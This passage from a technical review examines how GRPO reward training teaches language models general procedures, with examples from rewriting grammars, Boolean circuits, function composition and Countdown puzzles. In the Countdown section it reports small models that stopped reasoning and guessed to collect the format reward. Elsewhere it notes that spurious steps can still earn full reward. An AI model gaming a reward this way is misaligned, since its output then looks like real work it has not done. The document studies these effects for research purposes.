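The researchers also trained single-layer networks from tiny random weights, without most of the assumptions in the proof. When starting points were spread evenly along chains of 4, 8 or 12 vertices, accuracy was at least 99.3%. The networks solved 100% of test examples by direct traversal at 4 vertices and 94.2% at 12. A network trained on only the last four steps of 12-vertex chains solved every test example by direct traversal, including those that started eleven steps from the end. The researchers capped the output at about the length of a chain, which left little room for detours, so these runs are better evidence of length generalization than of a preference for the shorter route.

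For language models, the researchers replaced the chains with a shuffled list of equations in 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The prompt gives the value of at least one variable. Each of the others is 0 if the sum of one or two variables and a constant is even, and 1 if it is odd. The model must find the value of a target variable. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest path of dependencies leading to the target, which is 14 steps in the hardest set, Hard-15. The researchers used GRPO with a reward for the right answer in a prescribed format, and gave no instructions on how to reason.

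A second experiment tested a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems. The model's pretraining data were worked solutions to problems with two to ten operations, and the problems in the test set, Hard-20, required 20.

| Model and test | Trained on hard problems only | Trained on a mixture up to the test difficulty | Trained on a mixture that stops short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
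| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Hard-15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Hard-15 | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Model with synthetic pretraining, Hard-20 | 43.15% | 84.77% | 78.68% |

In the last column, the mixtures stop at size 10 for the first two models (dependency paths of up to nine steps) and at 17 operations for the third. Every answer in Hard-15 is 0 or 1, so scores of 52.9% and 50.2% are close to guessing, and these models learned almost nothing about solving hard problems from training on them alone. The Qwen model trained up to size 10 saw no path longer than nine steps in training, yet it got 91.6% right on 14-step paths. The bottom row uses a more lenient measure, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. Its figures show that easier problems help, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably the model carries out the procedure.

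The mixture helped because it included easier problems, not because it was more varied than a set of equally hard ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by comparing mixtures with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen scored 96.8% on Hard-15 after training on sizes 5, 10 and 15, and 52.9% after training on sizes 13, 14 and 15. With synthetic pretraining, the corresponding scores were 80.2% and 48.2%.

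"Easier" is relative to the model. In the word-problem experiment, the easiest training problems had ten operations, the most that pretraining had covered. Models trained only on very simple problems failed to generalize to hard ones. The theorem, however, allows every training example to be short. The language models evidently needed to practise something that the theory leaves out, perhaps keeping track of a longer text.

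### Which procedure the language model used

To find out how the trained Qwen model reached its answers, the researchers used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. An efficient method is to trace back from the target to a variable whose value is given, then compute forward. GPT-5.1 classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following this method.

This figure is reasonable evidence that the model wrote out a systematic procedure, but the sample included only correct solutions, and the classifier was instructed to judge the described strategy rather than whether the working was correct. The annotation also covered only the trained model, so it doesn't show whether the model already used this method before training with reward.

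The method may also vary with the problem. In one published solution to a Hard-15 problem with branching dependencies, the Qwen model starts from the known value and works forward, looking up missing variables as it needs them. Working forward makes sense here because a 14-step path through 15 variables uses all of them, leaving no irrelevant equations to avoid. Solving whichever equation has known inputs is also a general algorithm. The evidence that the model has a general procedure (its accuracy on longer paths) is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has this particular one (the 98%).

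### How far the proof reaches

Direct traversal and wandering are both general algorithms, so the theorem explains why training would favour a short general procedure over a long one, but not why it would favour a general procedure over a collection of heuristics.

The network in the proof could not have learned a collection of heuristics. It has one layer with a simplified, linear form of attention, and it starts out treating all vertices alike. This symmetry lasts throughout training because the training data are also symmetric across vertices and the proof uses exact averages over the data instead of samples. The network's behaviour can therefore be described by the probabilities of stepping forward, stepping back and switching chains, and it cannot store one rule for vertex 17 and another for vertex 23. In the experiments with random starting weights, the networks could have learned such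 separate rules, but they still learned direct traversal, though on chains of at most 12 vertices.

Heuristics are also of little use on the equation task, because a mistake at one step can flip the answer. The models trained only on hard problems found no shortcut much better than guessing. We cannot predict from these results which method training would favour on a task where a simple rule would earn 80% or 90% of the reward.

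The theorem also assumes a built-in forward preference, so it does not apply to a network that starts out more likely to step back. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify (RLVR), describes a toy case in which training reinforces a likely but inferior action instead of a better one that starts out rare. At the extreme, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in its model of training, a solution with zero initial probability never appears. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the question is how small the starting probability can be.

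Tsilivis and colleagues answer this for parity. Their theorem requires only that worked solutions are not exponentially rare in the pretraining data. Once a third of the model's answers are worked solutions, a model that always picks its most likely next token will write out the steps and get every answer right. Each round of training doubles the odds of a worked solution, so reaching a third takes six rounds from 1% and only 19 from one in a million, although starting that low requires far more samples per round. The reward in the theorem checks every written step, but in their experiments with GRPO, a reward that checks only the final answer also worked.

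The worked procedure does have to be learned before reward can spread it. When reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, the parity model's answers sometimes became longer without becoming correct. In seven-digit multiplication with worked solutions in a tenth of the texts, pretraining never taught the model to use them, and reinforcement learning had nothing to build on. (Experiments on rewriting symbols test more directly what pretraining must supply.)

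In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the network starts out knowing more about single steps and less about how to order them. The task is to apply a list of moves in order to a starting state and report the final state. The network can already carry out any single move perfectly, but it has to learn which move to look up next. Starting from there, outcome reward teaches this only for lists up to a critical length. Supervised training on every intermediate state works beyond that length because each step gets its own feedback.

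Mixing lengths also gets past it, as in multiplication. If each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, progress on one length starts to help with the next before the model has fully mastered the first. If the multiples are large, reward on the next length rises abruptly after a long wait. During that wait, the shorter problems continue to sharpen the network's attention even though scores on them have stopped improving.

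This sharpening is necessary because attention divides a fixed total among all the moves in the list. Suppose the correct move gets 100 times the weight of each of the other moves. In a list of 10 it receives 92% of the attention, but in a list of 1,000 only 9%. A network with the right lookup rule can therefore apply it almost perfectly to short lists and still fail on long ones.

The proof by Huang and colleagues also assumes that applying the moves in the wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the correct final state. A correct answer is then strong evidence that the network followed the intended steps, though there is a small chance that it guessed. This assumption largely replaces the reward for individual steps that would otherwise be needed, and many tasks do not satisfy it.

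## Rewriting symbols: how reward builds reusable shortcuts

Huang and colleagues' proof depends on the assumption that wrong steps almost never lead to the right answer. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' task, a model can take invalid steps and still earn full reward, but a program can detect every invalid step.

### The grammar and the token budget

The task has 20 symbols and a grammar, which is a list of rules that each let one symbol stand for a longer string. With the rule `b → dff`, a solver can expand `b` into `dff` or contract `dff` back into `b`. No two symbols expand into the same string, so each contraction has only one possible result.

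The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen single expansions and contractions. They then gave it strings made by repeatedly expanding one symbol. The model had to contract each string back to that symbol, writing out every step.

The obvious method is to find part of the string that matches a rule, contract it and repeat until one symbol is left. It matters which part is contracted first. In the published grammar, `qsn` contracts to `j`, but contracting `qs` to `a` leaves `an`, which no rule shortens.

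Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. Each step includes the whole string before and after the change, so longer strings leave room for fewer steps. At difficulty 1, a solution made of single contractions fits. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and at difficulty 3 it is two steps too long. The training problems were 60% difficulty 1, 20% difficulty 2 and 20% difficulty 3. The harder problems follow the same rules, so a model with enough room could solve them one contraction at a time, but within 256 tokens it has to find a shorter solution.

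The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format, each step began with the string the previous step produced, and the last symbol was correct. Otherwise it was 0. A single made-up step from the whole string to the correct symbol would therefore have earned full reward.

### Valid and invalid shortcuts

Suppose the grammar contains `b → dff`, `c → ae` and `a → bc`. The plain way to reduce `dffae` takes three steps:

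`dffae → bae → bc → a`

Each of these is a primitive contraction, which applies one rule. A macro contraction combines several contractions that depend on each other into one step. For example, `bae → a` contracts `ae` to `c` and then `bc` to `a` without writing `bc`. A parallel contraction applies separate rules in one step, as in `dffae → bc`. Any other rewrite, such as `dff → c` under these rules, is spurious. Pretraining contained only primitive contractions.

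During GRPO training, primitive contractions dominated the early successful answers. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later still. By the end, most of the macros the model wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing a stock of shortcuts instead of guessing new ones each time.

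These shortcuts let it solve problems that the pretrained model could not solve in the same space. The researchers tested the pretrained model on five groups of 16 problems, all too long for primitive contractions alone. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved ten in the easiest group, three in the next, one in the third and none in the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in the hardest groups within 16 attempts. Each group is a small sample, but the pretrained model failed in all of its more than 32,000 attempts at the two hardest groups.

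Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, did less well than GRPO on the same problems with the same reward. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning produced many steps that were not primitive contractions, but most of these attempted shortcuts were spurious. The GRPO model produced fewer spurious steps and many more valid shortcuts.

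### Why comparing answers filters shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this difference by the way GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Suppose that n answers in a group of G are correct. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so the advantages are

correct answer: √((G − n)/n)

wrong answer: −√(n/(G − n))

Now take any feature of an answer, such as a particular spurious contraction. Suppose it appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain it gives

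k⁺√((G − n)/n) − k⁻√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root on the right is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. GRPO makes a feature more common if it appears in a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, and less common in the opposite case. (The calculation leaves out some details of training, such as limits on the size of each update.)

For example, in a group of eight answers, a spurious step might appear in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones. The correct answer with the step has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. These advantages add up to about −1.15, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains on the two correct ones, so it copies the spurious step along with the rest of the answer that contains it.

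The contrast is smaller than it looks. The step appeared in six of the eight answers, or 75%, but in only 50% of those that rejection fine-tuning kept. A model that matched the kept answers exactly would therefore use the step less often than before. The researchers also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods push the model in the same direction. They attribute the difference to training on limited samples, where rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copies a few accepted answers and never pushes directly against the failures. This plausibly explains how GRPO filters shortcuts, but the counts of spurious steps are better evidence that it did.

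The comparison also shows why rewarding the whole answer can still teach a model something about individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO cannot separate useful steps from incidental ones within a single answer. But *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO does assign credit to parts of answers when several answers in a group begin with the same text. If the spurious step above were part of a shared opening, that opening would receive a net push of −1.15, even though one of the answers that began with it was correct.

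The same mechanism may explain why the shortcuts took so long to spread. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, show that if a step appears in a share p of answers and raises the chance of success by Δ, reward favours it in proportion to

p(1 − p)Δ

For the same Δ, a macro that appears in 25% of answers gets about 19 times as much push as one that appears in 1%, so useful shortcuts would spread slowly at first and then quickly.

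### When the filter lets bad reasoning through

GRPO rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning behind them is valid. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) states as a theorem that GRPO still makes valid reasoning more common as long as valid reasoning is more likely than invalid reasoning to give the right answer. The strength of this effect is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. For example, suppose 20% of answers use valid reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while invalid reasoning does so 30% of the time. An answer with valid reasoning then has an average advantage of about +0.97. If invalid reasoning also gives the right answer 90% of the time, the average advantage is zero.

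In the grammar task, a made-up contraction usually leads away from the right symbol, so β is probably low. It can be much higher on questions with only a few possible answers. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic problems where the model chooses among given candidates. When GRPO rewarded only the answer, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the share of answers that were both correct and supported by valid reasoning stayed low. Another language model judged validity, so this measure is less exact than the grammar's. The grammar experiment therefore shows that rewarding answers can favour valid shortcuts, but only where invalid ones fail often enough.

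### What pretraining has to supply

Random sequences of expansions and contractions contain short runs of contractions, which resemble pieces of a solution. To find out whether these runs mattered, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, choosing among them with equal probability picks the contraction 25% of the time. Giving contractions four times the weight, as in the main experiment, raises this to 4/7, or about 57%. It also makes consecutive contractions more likely.

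Models pretrained with a low contraction weight never reliably learned macro or parallel contractions from reward, and higher weights led to earlier and more frequent ones. Higher weights helped because they gave models practice in contracting several times in succession, not just because they showed them more contractions. To test this, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as the double-weight dataset but fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as one trained with no extra weight.

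This narrows what can be attributed to reward. Pretraining had already given the model some exposure to the basic procedure of repeated contraction, and reward made that procedure reliable and then shortened it. Runs of contractions may help because a network trained on many of them can predict the result of the next two steps. It may then occasionally write the second result directly, which gives GRPO a macro to reinforce.

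### Shortcuts with variables

In the grammar, a macro is always the same string of letters, so a network could store each one separately. The published grammar's 38 rules combine in pairs to form 204 two-step macros, which is a small number to memorize. The model's reuse of macros therefore doesn't show whether it has a general way of combining rules.

A second experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false. A primitive solution to A XOR (B XOR B) replaces B XOR B with false, then reduces A XOR false to A. A macro rewrites the whole expression as A in one step.

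The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and renamed the variables in every problem, so a macro never appeared twice as the same text. Supervised training taught the model what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one gate at a time, but it included none of the macros in the analysis. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

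They tested the trained model on 40 new circuits at each of four levels, where a primitive solution was one, two, three or four gates too long for the limit. In 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them. Every step in its successful answers was valid, so no success depended on a spurious shortcut. The researchers also counted how often it correctly used four kinds of macro on circuits where they applied:

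| Macro (X and Y can be any expression) | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first two results rule out memorized strings, because the model used each macro correctly with 20 or more different sets of variables. The third suggests something more general, because training never required this combination of gates, yet the model used it correctly on seven of nine circuits. Nine circuits is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

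In each of the first three macros, part of the expression has the same value whatever its inputs, and that value lets the outer gate be eliminated. The fourth has no such part. X AND Y cannot be simplified by itself, so one has to look at both gates together to see that the whole expression equals X. The model seems to have learned to combine two eliminations it already knew, even for gates it had not practised together, but it did not discover a new law of logic.

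The falling scores across the four levels also show that the model needs more than reliable macros. When a circuit is four gates too long, the model has to find several savings and fit them into one solution, and it managed this for only a tenth of such circuits.

### From two functions to several

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 25 text-transforming functions with meaningless names to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts marks around each character. Applying func_16 to `aab` and then func_15 gives `«a»«b»`, but the opposite order gives `«a»«a»«b»`, so the model has to get both the functions and their order right.

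The model first learned each function separately by rejection fine-tuning. The researchers showed it the definitions while it produced the training answers but removed them from the prompts when they trained it on those answers, so it had to remember what each function name meant. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, with a reward based only on the final string. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the reinforcement learning stage.

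With GRPO, accuracy on new combinations of two functions reached 64%. Accuracy rose from about 5% to around 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although training never combined more than two. Training on single functions with GRPO left accuracy on three or more near zero. Rejection fine-tuning on the two-function problems reached only 15% on two functions and at most 2.6% on three.

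These scores fall faster than independent errors would explain. If errors were independent, a model that gets 64% on two functions would apply each one correctly 80% of the time, and would get 51% on three and 41% on four. Later functions may be harder to apply because they receive stranger or longer strings. An analysis of the three-function problems fits this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the responses ignored that the functions were combined. Afterwards none did, and the most common failure was a mistake in applying a single function. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the responses, so the categories depend on its judgement. The model therefore seems to have learned to work through nested functions in order, but it applies individual functions unreliably.

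The training also helped on Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by rejection fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on combinations of text functions, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. Training on single text functions brought it to only about 20%. Practice in combining text functions did not help a model that lacked the basic Countdown skills. A general habit of finishing one operation and passing its result to the next could explain this transfer, which rules tied to particular text functions could not. However, the researchers measured only the improvement and did not identify what caused it.

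### Why other experiments found no such gain

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama may have learned to combine functions during ordinary pretraining. Two later experiments suggest that some ability of this kind is necessary.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if the earlier supervised data included chains of two. Without those examples it brought none, even though the model could solve the individual problems. In another experiment, they taught the model to work forward from the start of a calculation, backward from its result, or both. A model taught both methods learned to choose the right one for each type of problem, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. A model taught only one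 method never developed the other.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each model learned both operations perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test combinations in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then had no effect on two of the models but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0% to 47.6%. According to its training logs, Gemma could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning, which was evidently enough to start from.

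A few examples of combinations made a large difference. With 100 of them, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 6.4% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 45.2% afterwards. This helps explain why the experiments had different results. Llama solved about 5% of the three-function problems before it practised any combinations, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model went straight from single problems to chains of at least three, so there were probably few or no correct answers to reinforce.

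Once a model can solve a few combined problems, practising combinations teaches it more than practising their parts. Kong and colleagues used 24 of the text functions from Yuan and colleagues and started with a model trained on worked solutions to three-function problems. It solved 4.8% of new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. Training on three-function problems also improved accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points, so the model had learned to use the functions separately as well as in combination.

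### An algorithm with a growing table

Valid shortcuts can make an algorithm faster without making it less general, even though each one, like a heuristic, covers only one pattern. For example, someone who memorizes every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 can add long numbers two columns at a time. Their table has 10,000 entries instead of the 100 needed for single digits, but they still work from right to left and carry.

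Macros work in much the same way. Unlike a range rule for addition, which covers a whole sum, a macro replaces only part of a string. The model can therefore use it in a string of any length and continue with primitive contractions where no macro fits. A macro is also always valid, because it produces the same result as a series of valid steps.

The choice between shortcuts has no such guarantee. Contracting the first two letters of `qsn` is valid but leads to a dead end. The check on each step catches invalid rewrites, but it doesn't test whether the model chooses reliably among the valid ones. If the model chooses by rules of thumb that worked on the training strings, the rules could fail on longer or unusual strings even when every contraction is correct. The grammar model is therefore best described as having a general procedure for rewriting, though it may choose among rewrites partly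 by heuristics.

The Boolean circuit experiments show whether the model can produce a valid macro it never practised, but only for a few combinations of gates. Park and colleagues' Countdown experiments are a stronger test because they withhold a whole solution pattern from training.

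## Countdown: longer puzzles and new combinations

A solution to a Countdown puzzle is an expression that uses each given number once and equals the target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 8 and 9 and the target is 14, one solution is 2 × 9 / 3 + 8. An obvious general algorithm is to try every possible expression until one works.

### From a solution to a tree

Park and colleagues describe each solution by an expression tree. The root is the operation performed last, and its two branches hold what is on either side of it. In 2 × 9 / 3 + 8, the root is the plus sign, with three numbers on its left branch and one on its right. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A × B / C + D. Expressions that differ only trivially, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B), count as the same pattern. There are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

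The tree for A × B / C + D is left-heavy, while the tree for (A + B) × (C − D) is balanced. A right-heavy tree has its larger part after the root, as in A / (B − C / D). This pattern solves a puzzle that people find very hard, making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The answer is 8 / (3 − 8/3), since 3 − 8/3 is 1/3.

Park and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. An answer earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 if it was correct. The usual way of generating puzzles, from random numbers and operations, favours addition and subtraction, because multiplying or dividing random numbers rarely gives a whole number in the target range of 1 to 99. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an earlier dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared. A model could do well on such data with a few rules about sums and differences.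 The researchers therefore picked a pattern first and then looked for numbers that fitted it, which gave 99 of the 114 patterns about 4,000 examples each.

Even so, the smaller models often began by learning a shortcut. They stopped reasoning and guessed, which still earned the 0.1 reward for format. In some runs the model later gave up the shortcut, and sampling more answers per puzzle early in training helped. The smallest model gave it up in none of three runs when training contained only three-number puzzles or left out the right-heavy patterns, but in all three when training contained only four-number puzzles. In the chain-following task, by contrast, short examples made learning possible, though three runs per setting are too few to draw strong conclusions from the difference. The main results leave out the unstable runs, so they describe only training that worked.

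### What trying everything would score

All three models learned to solve longer puzzles than any in training. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models reached a pass@32 of 94%, 95% and 98% on four numbers, 68%, 68% and 75% on five, and 41%, 45% and 45% on six. The 7B model's results in more detail were:

| Numbers in puzzle | Possible expressions (at most) | Pass@32 before training | Pass@32 after | Average accuracy after | All 32 correct after |
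|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 2,304 | 36% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 5 | 66,960 | 8% | 75% | 46% | 15% |
| 6 | 2,515,680 | 2% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

(These figures come from the point just before the 7B model's training reward began to fall. By the end of training, its pass@32 on five numbers was down to 61%.)

Trying every possible expression would score 100% in every row, because the researchers built each puzzle from a solution. But the models could use only 1,024 tokens on a four-number puzzle and 4,096 on a six-number one. At ten tokens per expression, that is enough for about 100 of the 2,304 possibilities with four numbers, and about 400 of the 2.5 million with six. The 7B model got 86% of its four-number answers right, so it must have been good at choosing which expressions to try. The base models did far worse with the same limits, mostly guessing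 one expression after another until they ran out of tokens.

So the gap between 45% and 100% doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure. Proposing an expression, computing its value and comparing it with the target works however many numbers the puzzle has, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will propose the right expression in time. Researchers have found an internal circuit for the comparison step in one Countdown model.

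The failures are also concentrated in certain puzzles. If the 7B model had the same 17% chance on every attempt at every six-number puzzle, it would solve 99.7% of them at least once in 32 attempts, but it solved only 45%. Some puzzles are surely harder than others, but a model that missed more than half of them 32 times in a row was probably returning to the same few kinds of expression, as one would expect of a search guided by heuristics. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) uses an exact solver to list every valid solution to a three- or four-number puzzle, then tests separately whether a model reaches a given opening operation and whether it can finish from there. As the title indicates, the search narrows at the opening operation.

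### A pattern that training left out

To test new combinations, Park and colleagues held the pattern A/B + C out of training, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it once the solver works out one part. They gave the 1.5B model 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle both before and after training.

Before training, the model correctly used A/B + C in 127 of 10,240 attempts at puzzles built from that pattern, or 1.2%. Afterwards it did so in 5,631, or 55%. The base model had written the pattern 1,335 times across the whole test set, but less than a tenth of those uses were correct answers to puzzles built from it. After training, 99% of its uses were. The model could already write the pattern before training, and training mostly taught it when to do so.

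The model recovered the larger patterns unevenly. Correct use of A/B + C/D rose from 24 attempts to 7,159, or 70%, but correct use of (A/B + C)/D rose only from 0 to 21, or 0.2%. A puzzle built from one pattern can also have a solution that uses another, so the low figures may partly reflect puzzles that the model solved in some other way. This overlap is also a small weakness in the test, because the model may have earned some reward during training for solutions that happened to use the removed patterns.

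The results of a broader version of the experiment are harder to explain by coincidence. Models trained on a random half of the patterns still produced more than 95% of all patterns. They averaged close to 70% on four-number puzzles, compared with just over 80% for models trained on all the patterns.

These results are stronger evidence against whole-solution templates than against heuristics in general, because a heuristic can cover only part of a solution. For example, "If one number divides the target, try to make the other factor from the remaining numbers" is useful in many solution patterns, including ones absent from training. A model with enough such rules could assemble new combinations but still systematically miss some.

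### Committing to an operator too early

The models did not find all tree shapes equally easy. Balanced trees came first in training and right-heavy ones last. Park and colleagues also measured how often a final answer that used a given pattern was correct. For four-number patterns with division at the root, the averages were:

| Tree shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B)/(C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
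| Left-heavy | (A/B − C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

They attribute the weakness on right-heavy trees to a "lookahead bottleneck". A language model writes an expression from left to right. If it starts with "8 /" when the target is 24, the other three numbers have to make exactly 1/3, and the model has already written the division before working out whether they can. In a left-heavy expression, the model has written the difficult part by the time it reaches the last operation. After 2 × 9 / 3, which equals 6, it only has to add the remaining 8 to reach the target of 14.

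A solver that combined two numbers at a time would not have this problem. It could compute 8/3, subtract that from 3 and then divide 8 by the difference, whatever the order of these steps in the final expression. A model could do this in its chain of thought, so the weakness suggests that the smallest model tends to propose whole expressions and check them instead of building them from the inside out.

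Changing the notation is one way to test the explanation. The researchers trained a 3B model to write operations before their numbers, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). In this notation, every operation requires looking ahead, whichever side of the tree is heavier, and the gap between left- and right-heavy trees mostly disappeared. But in ordinary notation, the 3B model's gap was only one percentage point by the averages above, so there was little to remove.

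Park and colleagues call the bottleneck fundamental, which seems too strong. With subtraction at the root, the 7B model was slightly more accurate on right-heavy trees than on left-heavy ones (86% against 84%). For the larger models, the variation between runs is also larger than these differences. The order of learning is more robust, because it also appeared in a Qwen3 model and in a Llama model that had first practised the answer format.

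The order seems to come from learning by reward rather than from the arithmetic. When the researchers trained the 1.5B model to imitate correct solutions, it mastered right-heavy four-number patterns first and balanced ones last, although this was a single run with a lower threshold for mastery. A model that is shown the solution does not have to find it, so looking ahead may matter less. Imitation generalized less well to longer puzzles. The imitating model's pass@32 fell from 82% on four numbers to 33% on five, while the rewarded model's fell from 94% to 68%. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar contrast on other tasks. When supervised models failed on new combinations, they often reproduced familiar ones, while reinforcement learning weakened the bias towards combinations that were frequent in training.

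It is less certain that lookahead matters outside number puzzles. Park and colleagues examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs, on theorems whose proofs split into two parts. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its supervised training data but 29% of its own proofs after reinforcement learning. The model from before reinforcement learning wasn't available for comparison, so reward may not have caused the difference. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses tasks on data structures and treats dependencies between distant steps as a separate bottleneck from longer problems and from switching between skills. Lookahead seems to be one such dependency.

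### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

Countdown uses the same four operations throughout. Sun and colleagues built OMEGA, a benchmark with 40 problem generators across six areas of mathematics. For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems and tested it on harder instances, on combinations of separately trained skills, or on problems that call for a new strategy.

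Results on harder problems varied widely by subject. Training on the two easiest levels of zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who owns what, raised accuracy on those levels from 30% to 91%, and accuracy on harder ones reached 83%. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on the training levels but only 8 on harder ones. For greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3%, even when training covered the first four.

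The last result is striking because greatest common divisors have a well-known general algorithm. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues until the remainder is 0. For 21,385 and 2,961 the remainders are 658, 329 and 0, and the last nonzero remainder, 329, is the answer. A model that used this method and divided reliably would score well above 3%. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model didn't choose the method or made mistakes in the division.

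Training on separate skills did little to improve accuracy on problems that combined them. Accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%, for example, but gains on combined problems were typically under 6 points. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill in a pair with a neighbouring one reduced the gain substantially.

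New strategies were hardest. In one family, the training problems were polynomials that a solver can crack by testing a list of fractions as possible roots. A test problem was

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

No fraction solves this equation. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. After training, accuracy on problems like this was often 0%. Accuracy on one family of problems rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the familiar method, on variants simple enough for that method to work.

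In the matrix rank family (rank is the number of independent rows in a matrix), training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 percentage points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that called for another approach. Evidently, the base model had a method that worked on most of the latter problems, and training displaced it. This is the clearest evidence in OMEGA that reward can strengthen a narrow tactic while weakening a more widely useful one.

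A separate analysis of matrix rank concerns a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Row reduction, a mechanical procedure, finds the rank of any matrix. In the model's wrong answers, Sun and colleagues found that the share of the reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% for the smallest matrices to below 40% for the largest, while guesses about the answer took up more of it. The calculations that remained were more accurate on larger matrices, so slips in arithmetic don't explain the failures. The model could carry out the steps but did fewer of them just when they mattered most. (Another language model labelled the reasoning, and the analysis covered no correct answers.)

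### Problem families that started at zero

OMEGA's models began with some ability on most problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward could teach a method to a model that never succeeded at first. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of programming problems, some based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots that carry coloured tapes. The model writes a program in an invented language with two main kinds of instruction. One removes the colour at the front of the tape, which determines the next instruction, and the other adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues compare this to a restricted Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

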